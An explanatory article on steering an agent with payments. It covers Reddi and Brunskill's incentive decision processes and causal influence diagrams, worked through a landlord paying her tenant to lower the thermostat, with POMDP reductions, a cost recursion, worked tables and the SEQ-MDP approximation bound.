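# Steering another agent with incentives: incentive decision processes and causal influence diagrams

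## What does it mean to steer an agent with incentives?

Steering an agent with incentives means changing its choices by changing what its options are worth to it. The need arises when one party pays for somebody else's decisions. *Incentive Decision Processes* (Reddi and Brunskill, 2012) opens with two examples: a landlord who pays her tenant's heating bill, and an insurance company that pays for a customer's health care. The landlord can't set the tenant's thermostat and the insurer can't exercise for the customer, so to lower their costs they have to make the cheaper behaviour attractive to the person who chooses.

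Economists call the party that bears the cost the *principal* and the party whose choice causes it the *agent*. The agent may be a person, a firm or software, as long as it chooses among options to pursue a goal.

Suppose that, without any payment, the tenant keeps the flat at 23°C, which costs the landlord €100 a month. At 20°C the cost would be €60, so she would gain from any monthly payment below €40 that persuaded the tenant to switch. Keeping the flat at 23°C is the tenant's *default action*, 20°C is an *alternative action*, and the smallest payment for which the tenant would switch is the *acceptance threshold*. Most of the landlord's difficulties arise because she does not know this threshold.

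### Two senses of "incentive"

The word "incentive" can mean something one party offers another or a reason to act that existed before any offer.

The political theorist Ruth Grant treats incentives as offers. In *Ethics and Incentives*, Grant (2006) places them beside coercion and persuasion as ways in which some people get others to do what they want. According to a Cato Institute review, her later book defines an incentive more narrowly, as an extra benefit that is not a natural consequence of the action and that someone designs to change a person's choice. The reviewer objects that this clashes with everyday usage, since it leaves out ordinary wages and the obligation parents feel to raise their children well. The reviewer seems right about everyday usage, but the narrow meaning has a historical basis. In the Russell Sage Foundation's *An Interview with Ruth Grant*, she notes that Adam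 Smith did not use the term and traces its arrival in America to the early 20th century, when industrial managers and behaviourist psychologists were both arranging rewards to control what other people did.

Researchers who study artificial agents usually use "incentive" to mean a reason to act that already exists. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) traces an agent's incentives to its goal and environment together. A program that plays the video game Pong has an incentive to send the ball where its opponent cannot reach it, though nobody promised it anything for doing so. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) adds the examples of a chess player with an incentive to capture the opposing queen and a walker with an incentive to watch for obstacles. This approach is attractive because an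 analyst can predict behaviour, though imperfectly, without knowing how the agent works inside. The analyst only has to assume that the agent is smart enough to do what helps it reach its goal. The environment matters as much as the goal, since a safe altitude for an aeroplane is not a safe one for a helicopter.

Both senses apply in the landlord's flat. The tenant likes warmth and somebody else pays for it, so the tenant already has a reason to heat generously. The landlord created that reason unintentionally when she included heating in the rent. If she now offers €20 a month for keeping the flat at 20°C, she gives the tenant a new reason that competes with the old one. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026), a preprint about long-lived AI assistants, draws the same line between incentives a system already has and a mechanism that a principal installs. Su adds that an installed reward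 cannot change an agent's decision if it never enters that decision. For example, the landlord's offer would not affect the heating if it came in a letter that the tenant never opened.

From here on, *offer* means a payment the principal promises if the agent takes a named action, and *incentive* means a reason to act that comes from the agent's goal and environment, whether or not anyone intended it. Reddi and Brunskill call an offer an "incentive".

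### Three obstacles

The landlord would offer exactly the tenant's threshold if she knew it, could see the thermostat, and had a tenant who decided each month without considering later ones. Each of these conditions can fail.

The tenant's preferences are hidden from the landlord, who does not know whether €10 would be enough or whether it would take €30. Economists call the resulting problem adverse selection. An electricity company faces it on a larger scale because, as *A Perspective on Incentive Design* (Ratliff, Dong and colleagues, 2019) points out, it cannot tell which customers work from home or have a medical condition that requires a warm house. Asking people about their preferences is unreliable. A calculating tenant would name a high figure, and Reddi and Brunskill observe that some people do not know their own preferences about exercise or healthy food, or are in denial about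 them.

*Hidden actions.* The landlord may see only the gas bill, not the tenant's actions. A high bill could mean a warm flat or a cold month, so a payment tied to the bill rewards or punishes the tenant partly for the weather. Economists call this problem moral hazard, a term from insurance. *Contract theory* (Ellingsen, Persson and Persson, 2016) explains that an insurer that could see every careless act could cover true accidents in full and refuse to pay for recklessness. Real insurers cannot see that much, so they leave part of each loss with the customer.

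An agent that anticipates the principal's response may change its behaviour to get a larger incentive. If the landlord raises her offer after every refusal, a tenant who would accept €20 may turn it down and wait for €30. Some electricity companies pay households for using less than their usual amount at peak times, and Ratliff and colleagues report that consumers have inflated their usual amount just before these times to collect a larger payment.

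Few models address all of this at once. Reddi and Brunskill's main model, the *incentive decision process*, focuses on hidden preferences. The principal sees what the agent does, and the agent is *myopic*, meaning it cares only about its reward in the current round. In the standard model of contracts, by contrast, the principal knows what each action costs the agent but cannot see which action the agent takes (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026, *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*).

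### The concepts behind the models

*Expected utility* is the average value of the possible outcomes to a decision-maker, weighted by their probabilities. A principal who counts costs calculates expected cost the same way and tries to keep it low. Say the landlord thinks the tenant's threshold is €10, €20 or €30, each equally likely. An offer of €20 then succeeds with probability 2/3. If it succeeds, she pays €60 for heating and €20 to the tenant, and if it fails, she pays the usual €100. Her expected cost is 2/3 × 80 + 1/3 × 100, or about €86.67. Offers of €10 and €30 both have an expected cost of €90, because the tenant would probably refuse €10 and would probably accept less than €30. For a single month, €20 is the best offer.

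A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation the decision-maker can be in. One possible policy for the landlord is to start at €20, go to €30 after a refusal, and stay at €20 after an acceptance. The myopic tenant's policy is to accept any offer at or above the threshold. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has higher expected utility, and there may be several optimal policies.

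Once choices repeat, the decision-maker also has to consider how today's action changes tomorrow's situation. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a cost for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The expected total cost of following a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ with $H$ steps to go is

$$V_\pi^{H}(s)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,\big[c(s,\pi(s),s')+\gamma V_\pi^{H-1}(s')\big].$$

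For each state $s'$ that could come next, the formula adds the cost of this step to the expected cost of everything after it, then averages over the possibilities. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less when it is below 1.

The landlord's boiler is a small example without discounting. A sound boiler burns €80 of gas a month and a worn one €120. A sound boiler wears out by the following month with probability 1/2, unless the landlord spends €15 to service it. With two months to go, servicing costs 80 + 15 + 80 = €175 in total, while skipping the service costs 80 + 1/2 × 80 + 1/2 × 120 = €180 on average, so she should service it. With one month to go, she should skip the service, because there is no later month in which it could save gas. A landlord who minimised each month's cost separately would never service the boiler.

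The landlord can inspect a boiler, but not the tenant's threshold. Researchers model such problems as a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, in which the decision-maker sees only observations that depend on the state, never the state itself. Here the threshold is the hidden state, the landlord's possible offers are her actions, and the tenant's yes or no is the observation. She bases her decisions on a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible states. Her belief starts at 1/3 for each of €10, €20 and €30. If the tenant refuses €20, only €30 remains possible. If the tenant accepts €20, €30 is ruled out and €10 and €20 each have probability 1/2.

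The belief sums up everything useful in the history of offers and answers, so a policy for a POMDP can map beliefs to actions. An offer may therefore be worth making partly to learn from the answer, which makes planning hard. Reddi and Brunskill warn that computing an optimal policy for a POMDP can take doubly exponential time, and much of their paper is about how to avoid this when planning offers.

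The remaining concept is the *causal graph*, in which each node is a variable and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. The arrows never form a loop. Everitt and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm can prompt a call from the security company. Hearing the alarm is a reason to suspect a burglar, but setting it off by hand makes the call more likely without making a burglary more likely. In general, intervening on a variable can change the variables downstream of it but not those upstream.

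In the graph of the flat, one arrow runs from the thermostat to gas consumption and another from gas consumption to the bill. The outdoor temperature also affects gas consumption. Turning down the thermostat lowers the bill. A rebate from the gas supplier also lowers the bill, but in this graph it doesn't change the flat's temperature. The graph shows only which variables affect which, so the analyst has to add probabilities to calculate how large the effects are. *Causal influence diagrams* (CIDs) extend such graphs with nodes for an agent's decisions and for what it values.

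### How the two lines of work developed

Economists studied the principal's problem first. George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars dealt with hidden information. It identified conditions under which the market shuts down because buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, even though buyers and sellers could have agreed on a price. Work on hidden actions advanced sharply in 1979, when Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell independently showed that an optimal *contract*, a rule that pays the agent according to observed results, should use every result that carries information about what the agent did. Ellingsen and colleagues give the example of a manager whose share price rises with the whole industry. Pay tied to the share price alone would reward her for luck, so the owners do better to base it on how her firm performs compared with similar ones. Holmström shared the 2016 economics prize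 with Oliver Hart for work on contracts.

The economists' models mostly described one-off situations that the principal already knew a good deal about. According to Ratliff and colleagues, control theorists added environments that change over time, and machine-learning researchers added methods that learn from experience with little prior knowledge, but the three groups worked largely separately. Computer scientists have since taken up contract theory too. Dütting and colleagues count AI agents among its new applications, and ask whether a company should pay for a marketing agent based on its results instead of the amount of text it generates.

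Within AI research, Zhang, Parkes and colleagues developed what they called policy teaching and environment design. As Reddi and Brunskill describe the early version, an agent acts in an MDP according to a reward function that the principal cannot see, and the principal attaches extra rewards to the states, watches what the agent does, and adjusts the rewards until it finds the best set. The aim was to bring about a particular pattern of behaviour within a small number of interactions. Reddi and Brunskill studied a simpler agent, which picks from the same short list of actions every round, and their principal tries to minimise total cost over a long relationship, including the cost of finding out what the agent will accept.

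Influence diagrams originated separately, as a tool for advising decision-makers. *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard, Matheson and colleagues, 2006) recalls that analysts first used them in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to measure the value of information gathered by the US Defense Intelligence Agency. A conventional decision tree, with a branch for every scenario, would have been too large. The diagrams needed fewer probability estimates, and they also helped analysts, experts and policy makers talk to one another. By 2005, they were used throughout decision analysis, according to *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), and *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence* (Boutilier, 2005) credited them with a substantial effect on AI research. Koller and Milch had by then extended them to several agents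 with separate goals, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces the later causal models of games to that extension.

The purpose of the diagrams changed when researchers began to draw them for decisions that were not their own. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) "invert the perspective" by using the diagram to predict what a machine-learning system will do once its designers have trained it towards some objective. Much of the old mathematics carries over. The calculation that once put a value on intelligence reports can now indicate whether a system that predicts students' grades would gain from knowing an applicant's gender. More recently, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies CIDs to the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

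Everitt and colleagues also explain why their work differs so much from mechanism design, the economic theory of how to set rules for people with private preferences. Someone who builds an agent chooses its objective, so private preferences are a minor concern, and the hard part is working out what the objective will lead the agent to do in its environment. The landlord has to deal with both problems because she did not choose her tenant's preferences.

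Some work has combined ideas from the two fields. The survey *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes work by Schumacher and Thysen (2022) on contracts with an agent who has the wrong causal graph. In the survey's example, the agent overlooks the harm that cold calling does to a firm's reputation, and so overestimates what the calls achieve. The principal can then get her to make calls that would otherwise have been too expensive to induce.

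## How does an incentive decision process work?

In each round of an incentive decision process, or IDP, the principal names one action and promises a payment for it. The agent either takes that action and collects the payment, or takes its default action. The principal sees which action the agent took, bears the cost, and can change its offer for the next round. Reddi and Brunskill ask how the principal should choose these offers to minimize its expected total cost.

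### The parts of the model

The agent has $N+1$ actions, $a_1,\dots,a_{N+1}$. Action $a_n$ gives the agent a reward $R_n$ and costs the principal $c_n$. The principal knows $c_n$ but cannot see $R_n$. Both rise with $n$, so the agent's favorite action, $a_{N+1}$, is also the most expensive one for the principal. This is the default action, and the other $N$ are alternative actions. In the flat, the default would be 23°C and the alternatives might be the whole degrees from 18°C to 22°C.

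The principal chooses each payment from a finite list of $K$ offers, $\delta_1<\delta_2<\dots<\delta_K$. If it offers $\delta$ for $a_n$, the agent compares $R_n+\delta$ with $R_{N+1}$, the reward from ignoring the offer. The other alternative actions don't matter in that round, because without a payment each of them is worse for the agent than the default. The acceptance threshold for $a_n$ is therefore the difference

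$$t_n=R_{N+1}-R_n.$$

If a month at 23°C is worth €90 to the tenant and a month at 20°C is worth €70, the threshold for 20°C is €20. An accepted offer costs the principal $c_n+\delta$ in that round, and a refused offer costs $c_{N+1}$.

The principal starts with a prior $P_0$, a joint probability distribution over the thresholds of all the alternative actions. The horizon $H$ is the number of rounds. If it is infinite, the principal discounts later costs by a factor $\gamma$ below 1.

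Reddi and Brunskill are slightly inconsistent about an offer that equals the threshold. They first write that the agent accepts only if $R_n+\delta$ exceeds $R_{N+1}$, so an agent with a €20 threshold would refuse €20. But they also define $t_n$ as the least offer that works, and they count $\delta=t_n$ as accepted when they describe what the principal learns from each answer. Their algorithm depends on the second convention, and the calculations below follow it. A landlord who worries about ties can add a cent to each offer.

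### The assumptions

The agent is myopic, so it answers truthfully, since turning down a worthwhile offer would only cost it money now. Its answers don't depend on whether it knows the principal's costs or the list of possible offers. Reddi and Brunskill think myopia is reasonable when the agent is not adversarial, or when it cannot state its preferences, such as a baby learning a new behaviour. Tenants who refuse in order to get a better offer later need a different analysis.

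Preferences are static, so the tenant's threshold in the tenth month is the same as in the first. The answers are also free of noise, so a tenant who would accept €20 always accepts it.

The principal knows its own costs and how the agent ranks the actions. A landlord can guess a tenant's ranking of thermostat settings fairly safely, because among settings below the tenant's favourite, a warmer one is probably better for the tenant and certainly more expensive for the landlord. An insurer would have more trouble guessing how its customers rank exercise programmes, because the one that saves it the most money might not be the one they dislike most. If there are only two actions, the principal just needs to know which one is the default.

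Two further assumptions concern the list of offers. Every threshold is on the list, so for each alternative action there is some offer that the agent will accept. And even the most expensive alternative action, together with the largest offer, costs the principal less than the default:

$$c_N+\delta_K<c_{N+1}.$$

So the principal always prefers an acceptance to a refusal, and it can always get one by offering $\delta_K$. This excludes a tenant who would want €50 for a change that saves the landlord €40. If such tenants were possible, the landlord would also have to decide when to stop making offers. It wouldn't be hard to include them by adding "no offer works" as a possible threshold above all the others.

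A policy that is optimal given the prior $P_0$ may still do badly if $P_0$ is wrong. Suppose the tenant needs €30, but the landlord ruled that out in advance. She then gave probability zero to a refusal of €20, so when the tenant refuses, she cannot use the usual rule for updating probabilities to work out what to believe next.

Later models relax some of these assumptions and keep others. *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (2020) again has a myopic agent and a principal that pays only if the agent takes the named action, but the agent's situation can now change from round to round. In *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (2023), the principal doesn't know each action's average value to itself. It can attach payments to all the actions at once, and the agent takes the one with the highest reward, including the payment. The payments still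 have to be large enough to change the agent's ranking of the actions, much as Reddi and Brunskill's model requires every threshold to be on the list.

### Why the principal faces a POMDP

The landlord's problem in the first section was a POMDP because she could not see the tenant's threshold. With $N$ alternative actions, there are $N$ hidden thresholds, and the principal chooses among $N\times K$ action-offer pairs.

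POMDPs are hard to solve in general. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) summarises the proven results. With a finite number of rounds, deciding whether some policy reaches a given total reward is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. With an infinite horizon and discounting, an algorithm can approximate the optimal value to any desired accuracy, but the computation may be too large to be practical. Much of the difficulty arises because there are infinitely many beliefs, and an optimal policy needs an action for each one that could come up.

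In an IDP, unlike in most POMDPs, nothing random happens after the start. The thresholds never change, and together with the offer they fully determine the answer. Researchers call this a deterministic POMDP. *Deterministic POMDPs Revisited* (Bonet, 2009) gives examples that include the game Mastermind and the puzzle of finding a counterfeit coin with a balance scale. In Mastermind the secret code is fixed, and the player is uncertain only about which code it is. The landlord is likewise uncertain only about the thresholds, but each of her guesses can cost her money.

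In a deterministic POMDP, the number of states that the decision-maker considers possible never grows, and only finitely many beliefs can arise, though their number can still be enormous. Bonet cites Michael Littman's upper limit of $(1+S)^S$ beliefs for $S$ hidden states. For a landlord with one alternative action and 20 possible thresholds, this is about $2.8\times10^{26}$. In *Contributions on complexity bounds for Deterministic Partially Observed Markov Decision Process*, Vessaire, Chancelier and colleagues (2023) prove a much lower limit for a subclass that includes this problem because the threshold never moves. Their formula gives about 21 million beliefs, while the true number is 210.

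### Why one alternative action makes the problem easy

With a single alternative action there is one threshold, $t_1$, which is at most $\delta_k$ if the agent accepts $\delta_k$ and greater than $\delta_k$ if it refuses. Each answer therefore cuts off the top or the bottom of the range of possible thresholds, leaving an unbroken range from some $\delta_i$ to some $\delta_j$.

The answer doesn't change the relative probabilities of the thresholds that survive. If €10 was twice as likely as €20 before the landlord ruled out €30, it is still twice as likely afterwards. She can recover her whole belief from the prior and the two ends of the range:

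$$P(t_1=\delta_l\mid i,j)=\frac{P_0(\delta_l)}{\sum_{m=i}^{j}P_0(\delta_m)}\qquad\text{for } i\le l\le j.$$

There are $K(K+1)/2$ ways to choose the two ends of the range, so the number of possible beliefs is $O(K^2)$, meaning it grows at most in proportion to $K^2$. Three offers give six ranges, one fewer than the number of non-empty sets of three thresholds. The missing set contains the lowest and highest thresholds without the middle one, and it never occurs because no answer could remove the middle one alone. Twenty offers give the 210 ranges mentioned above, compared with more than a million non-empty sets.

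The principal always knows the current range, so it can treat the range as the state of an ordinary MDP. Reddi and Brunskill call it surprising that an IDP of this kind reduces to an MDP of polynomial size.

The reduction depends on reliable answers. If the tenant sometimes refused a worthwhile offer by accident, a refusal would make low thresholds less likely without ruling them out. The landlord would have to remember how often the tenant had accepted and refused each offer, and the number of possible beliefs would grow with the number of rounds. Vessaire and colleagues point out that one can make a noisy problem deterministic by treating all the future noise as part of the hidden starting state. But the starting state then has many more possible values, 1,024 times as many if each of ten answers depends on a coin flip.

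### The recursion

Let $V^h(i,j)$ be the lowest expected cost when $h$ rounds remain and the threshold is between $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$. No cost remains after the last round, so $V^0(i,j)=0$.

The principal never gains from an offer outside the range, since the agent would certainly refuse anything below $\delta_i$ and needs no more than $\delta_j$. The agent is certain to accept $\delta_j$, so the principal learns nothing from offering it. If the principal repeats this offer until the end, it pays $h(c_1+\delta_j)$.

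A lower offer $\delta_k$ is a gamble. Let $q_k$ be the probability that the agent accepts it, found by adding up the probabilities of $\delta_i$ to $\delta_k$ in the current belief. The expected cost is then

$$Q^h(i,j,k)=q_k\big[c_1+\delta_k+V^{h-1}(i,k)\big]+(1-q_k)\big[c_2+V^{h-1}(k+1,j)\big].$$

The first bracket is the cost after a yes: this round's heating and payment, plus the cheapest way to continue with the range cut from above. The second is the cost after a no, with the default cost $c_2$ and the range cut from below. The principal takes the cheapest option:

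$$V^h(i,j)=\min\Big\{h(c_1+\delta_j),\ \min_{i\le k<j}Q^h(i,j,k)\Big\}.$$

Reddi and Brunskill's pseudocode omits $c_1$ from the cost of an accepted offer, although the cost model in their text includes it. This makes refusals look more expensive than they are, so a program that follows the pseudocode may stop trying lower offers too early.

The formula compares gambling now with paying $\delta_j$ until the end. It leaves out plans to pay $\delta_j$ for a while and gamble later. Reddi and Brunskill prove that the principal can ignore such plans. Some optimal policy never returns to a belief it has left, and if it stays at a belief for a second round, it stays there until the end.

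The first half of this holds because the range can only shrink. The paper sketches an argument for the second half by reordering the offers. Suppose the landlord plans to pay €20 for three months and then try €10. She could instead try €10 in the first month and move the three months at €20 to the end. A myopic tenant with static preferences gives the same answers in either order, so the landlord's total cost is the same. If the tenant accepts €10, she can spend even less, because she no longer needs to pay €20 in those last three months.

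With an infinite horizon, a policy needs only one offer for each range, regardless of the month. There are $O(K^2)$ ranges and at most $K$ sensible offers in each, and each offer leads to at most two new ranges. If the program stores each value it computes, it runs in $O(K^3)$ time. For 100 offers, there are about 172,000 combinations of a range and an offer, which a laptop can evaluate almost instantly. The standard method for a general MDP with the same numbers of states and actions would take time proportional to $K^5/(1-\gamma)$ and give only a nearly optimal policy.

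With a finite horizon, the best offer also depends on how many rounds remain. This adds only a factor of $\min(H,K)$ to the running time, because each gamble removes at least one threshold and the principal can therefore gamble at most $K-1$ times.

### Ten months in the flat

The landlord from the first section pays €100 a month for heating at 23°C and €60 at 20°C, and the tenant's threshold is €10, €20 or €30 with equal probability. Subtracting €50 from each monthly bill lowers the cost of every policy equally, so the best policy stays the same. In units of €10, the default action (23°C) then costs 5, the alternative (20°C) costs 1, and the offers are 1, 2 and 3.

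The calculation starts from the last month, when the best offer is 2, as in the one-month example in the first section. Its expected cost is 3.67, compared with 4 for either of the other offers.

Suppose a range has two possible thresholds, 1 and 2, and $h$ rounds remain. The landlord can offer 2 every round and pay 3 each time, for a total of $3h$. If she first offers 1 instead and the tenant accepts, she pays $2h$ in total. If the tenant refuses, she pays 5 in that round and 3 in each of the other $h-1$ rounds, for a total of $3h+2$. The average of these two totals is $2.5h+1$, which is less than $3h$ only if $h$ is greater than 2. The other two-threshold ranges work the same way.

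| Possible thresholds | Best offer with $h$ rounds left | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $2h$ |
| 2 | 2 | $3h$ |
| 3 | 3 | $4h$ |
| 1 or 2 | 2 if $h$ is 1 or 2, then 1 | $3h$ if $h$ is 1 or 2, then $2.5h+1$ |
| 2 or 3 | 2 | $3.5h+0.5$ |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2, with 1 equally good from $h=3$ | 3.67 for $h=1$, 7 for $h=2$, then $3h+1.33$ |

With ten rounds to go and all three thresholds possible, a first offer of 2 has an expected cost of

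$$\tfrac23(3+23.5)+\tfrac13(5+36)=31.33.$$

The 23.5 is the expected cost of the remaining nine rounds when she knows only that the threshold is in the range from 1 to 2, and the 36 is the cost of nine rounds when she knows it is 3. A first offer of 1 also gives an expected total cost of 31.33. A first offer of 3 followed by the best continuation gives 32.33, because she pays 4 in the first round and learns nothing about the threshold.

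The landlord's total over ten rounds depends on which threshold the tenant turns out to have:

| Policy | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the threshold | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Optimal, first offer 2 | 21 | 32 | 41 | 31.33 |
| Optimal, first offer 1 | 20 | 32 | 42 | 31.33 |
| Minimises only the current round's cost | 30 | 30 | 41 | 33.67 |
| Always offers 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

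With the €50 a month added back, the optimal policy costs €813 on average and the short-sighted policy costs €837. Knowing the threshold exactly would reduce the cost to €800.

The short-sighted landlord makes an optimal first offer of 2, but she makes a mistake after the tenant accepts it. For the current month alone, offering 2 again costs 3, while trying 1 costs 3.50 on average, so she offers 2 again. The same comparison leads her to the same choice every month after that. If the tenant would have accepted 1, she overpays by 1 every month until the end.

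This mistake costs more the longer the relationship lasts. Over $h$ rounds, the short-sighted landlord pays $(h+1)/3$ more than a landlord who knows the threshold, which is 3.67 for ten rounds and 33.67 for a hundred. A landlord who follows the optimal policy pays only 1.33 more in either case, because by the third round they have either found the threshold or will pay nothing further to find it.

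### What a refusal costs and what it can save

A refusal costs the landlord money only once, while a lower accepted offer saves her money in every remaining round. In the range from 1 to 2, a refused offer of 1 costs her 5 in that round, which is 2 more than the 3 she could have paid. An accepted offer of 1 saves her 1 in that round and 1 in each later round. The two answers are equally likely, so offering 1 saves her money on average if more than 2 rounds are left, counting the current one.

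The same comparison works for any two neighbouring offers. If the threshold is $\delta_i$ with probability $p$ and $\delta_{i+1}$ otherwise, the lower offer is worth trying when

$$p\,h\,(\delta_{i+1}-\delta_i)>(1-p)\,(c_2-c_1-\delta_{i+1}).$$

The left side is the expected saving over the remaining rounds, and the right side is the expected loss from a refusal. In the range from 2 to 3, a refusal costs only 1 more than the safe offer, since the landlord would otherwise have paid 4, so the gamble is worth taking even with only two rounds left. She is therefore quicker to test an offer of 2 against 3 than an offer of 1 against 2.

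By the same inequality, she would need more rounds to justify the lower offer if a refusal lost her more or if she thought the tenant was less likely to accept. In a badly insulated flat where the default costs 11 instead of 5, a refusal in the range from 1 to 2 would lose her 8, and she would need more than eight rounds. In the original flat, she would need more than six if she thought there was only one chance in four that the tenant would accept 1. A landlord with no fixed end date who discounts the future would try the lower offer only if her discount factor was above 1/2.

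Starting at 1 and starting at 2 tie only because of the numbers in this example. Starting at 1 avoids overpaying a tenant whose threshold is 1, which saves 1. But a tenant whose threshold is 3 then refuses twice instead of once, and with a default cost of 5, the second refusal also costs 1. If the default cost were any higher, starting at 2 would be better.

The landlord is sometimes better off not learning the smallest incentive the tenant would accept. For example, if two months remain and the tenant has just accepted 2, she has nothing to gain from finding out whether 1 would have been enough. Reddi and Brunskill contrast this with preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning, which aim to identify what an agent wants from its answers to questions or from its behaviour. A principal in an IDP wants this information only when it expects to gain at least as much from using the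 information as it loses by getting it.

For the same reason, the quickest way to find the threshold may not be the cheapest. A landlord with a long list of possible offers could use binary search, trying the middle one, then the middle of whatever remains, and so on. In the worst case, no other method finds the threshold with fewer offers. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2020) describes the reverse problem, in which a seller repeatedly names a price to buyers who all have the same hidden value for the product. A refusal loses the whole sale, while a price slightly too low loses only the difference. Over $T$ rounds, binary search can lose an amount that grows like $\log T$ compared with a seller who knew the value.

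A more careful search loses at most an amount proportional to $\log\log T$, which is far less when $T$ is large. The seller starts low and raises the price in coarse steps until a buyer refuses, then returns to the last accepted price and continues in much finer steps. This takes more offers than binary search, but there is only one refusal at each step size. A landlord would start with a high offer and work downwards. Nedelec and colleagues give these results as guarantees for a seller with no prior, so a landlord with ten months and three possible offers can't use them to decide what to offer. She can use the recursion, which accounts for her prior and the number of months left.

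## What if there are several behaviours to pay for?

The landlord could also pay her tenant to keep the flat at 19°C. Suppose heating then costs her €50 a month, compared with €60 at 20°C and €100 at the tenant's usual 23°C. Paying for 20°C may still be the better deal. If the tenant wants €30 for 19°C but only €10 for 20°C, the landlord pays €80 a month in total at 19°C and €70 at 20°C. She now has to find out two thresholds and choose which temperature to pay for.

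If she knew every threshold, she would pick the action with the lowest total cost, $c_n+t_n$. Because $t_n=R_{N+1}-R_n$, this is also the action with the highest $R_n-c_n$, the agent's reward minus the principal's cost. *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024) measures a principal's losses against the same choice in a similar model. An informed landlord would therefore choose the temperature that is best for her and the tenant combined. She would also keep the whole gain, since she pays the tenant only enough to make up for the colder flat.

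### What one answer reveals about other actions

A colder flat is worse for the tenant, so the thresholds follow the ranking of the actions: $t_1\ge t_2\ge\dots\ge t_N$. With two alternative actions and offers of €10, €20 and €30, this leaves six possible pairs of thresholds instead of nine.

If the tenant accepts €20 for 19°C, the same €20 would also be enough for 20°C, so the landlord can rule out a threshold of €30 for either. If the tenant refuses €20 for 20°C, the threshold there must be €30, and the threshold for 19°C must also be €30 because it cannot be lower. In general, an acceptance can lower the upper limit on the threshold for every action the agent likes better, and a refusal can raise the lower limit for every action it likes less.

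The landlord still needs to remember only a range for each action, because her prior and the $N$ ranges together fix her belief. Each action has $K(K+1)/2$ possible ranges, which gives $O(K^{2N})$ beliefs. For the five temperatures from 18°C to 22°C and 20 offers, there are up to $210^5$, or about 400 billion, combinations of ranges. The ranking excludes many of them, but the exact method slows down quickly with more actions. With an infinite horizon, its running time is $O(NK^{2N+1})$, so with 20 offers each extra temperature multiplies the time by more than 400.

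### Settling one action at a time

Reddi and Brunskill propose an approximation called SEQ-MDP, which restricts the order in which the principal can make offers. The principal starts with the action that costs it least and must find the exact threshold for that action before moving to the next. It can stop at any point and keep paying for the best deal it has found. A landlord who follows this rule has to find the threshold for 19°C before she can make an offer for 20°C, even though a refusal at 20°C might have settled both.

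In return, she has much less to keep track of. A state of the SEQ-MDP consists of the action she is testing, the best deal among the actions she has already settled, and the range for the current threshold. With $N$ actions to test, at most $NK$ possible best deals and $O(K^2)$ ranges, there are $O(N^2K^3)$ states. Ignoring constant factors, five temperatures and 20 offers give 200,000 states, compared with about $10^{13}$ for $K^{2N}$. Finding the best infinite-horizon policy takes $O(N^2K^4)$ time.

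These figures leave out the work of updating probabilities. A prior stored as an arbitrary table of joint probabilities has up to $K^N$ entries, and the principal has to add up many of them to work out how likely the agent is to accept an offer. With 20 offers, that is manageable for five actions (3.2 million entries) but not for ten. Reddi and Brunskill suggest priors with a simpler structure and leave the details to future work.

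The count of states also assumes that the principal can forget most of what it learned about earlier actions. This is safe if every combination of thresholds that fits the ranking is equally likely, but it may not be for other priors once there are three or more alternatives. For example, a tenant who wants the same payment for 18°C as for 19°C may dislike any change, and would then probably want about as much for 20°C. The landlord can only infer this by remembering both thresholds, and a SEQ-MDP state might record only one.

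### Why the extra cost has a limit

Let $V^*$ be the expected cost of the best unrestricted policy and $V^{seq}$ that of the best policy under the SEQ-MDP rule. Reddi and Brunskill's bound is

$$V^{seq}\le V^*+\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\delta_k-\delta_1)+N(c_{N+1}-c_1).$$

The proof describes one simple policy that obeys the rule and adds up what that policy could waste. The best SEQ-MDP policy can't cost more on average than this one.

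The simple policy begins with the largest offer for the cheapest action and lowers it one step at a time until the agent refuses. The last accepted offer is then the threshold. The agent would certainly accept the same amount for the next action, so the principal starts one step lower there and continues downwards. A tenant who wants €30 for 19°C and €10 for 20°C would respond as follows:

| Month | Offer | Answer | Landlord's total cost | Cost above €70 |
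|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €30 for 19°C | Yes | €80 | €10 |
| 2 | €20 for 19°C | No | €100 | €30 |
| 3 | €20 for 20°C | Yes | €80 | €10 |
| 4 | €10 for 20°C | Yes | €70 | €0 |

From the fifth month on, she pays €70, the least that this tenant would ever accept. Finding the right deal has cost her €50.

While the principal is testing, the agent accepts each offer size at most once, because every acceptance leads to a lower offer. It also refuses at most once per action, because a refusal settles that action's threshold. The testing therefore takes at most $K+N$ rounds. Reddi and Brunskill bound the waste at $\delta_k-\delta_1$ for each accepted offer and $c_{N+1}-c_1$ for each refusal. In the flat, this gives at most €30 for all the accepted offers and €100 for all the refusals, so the total waste is at most €130.

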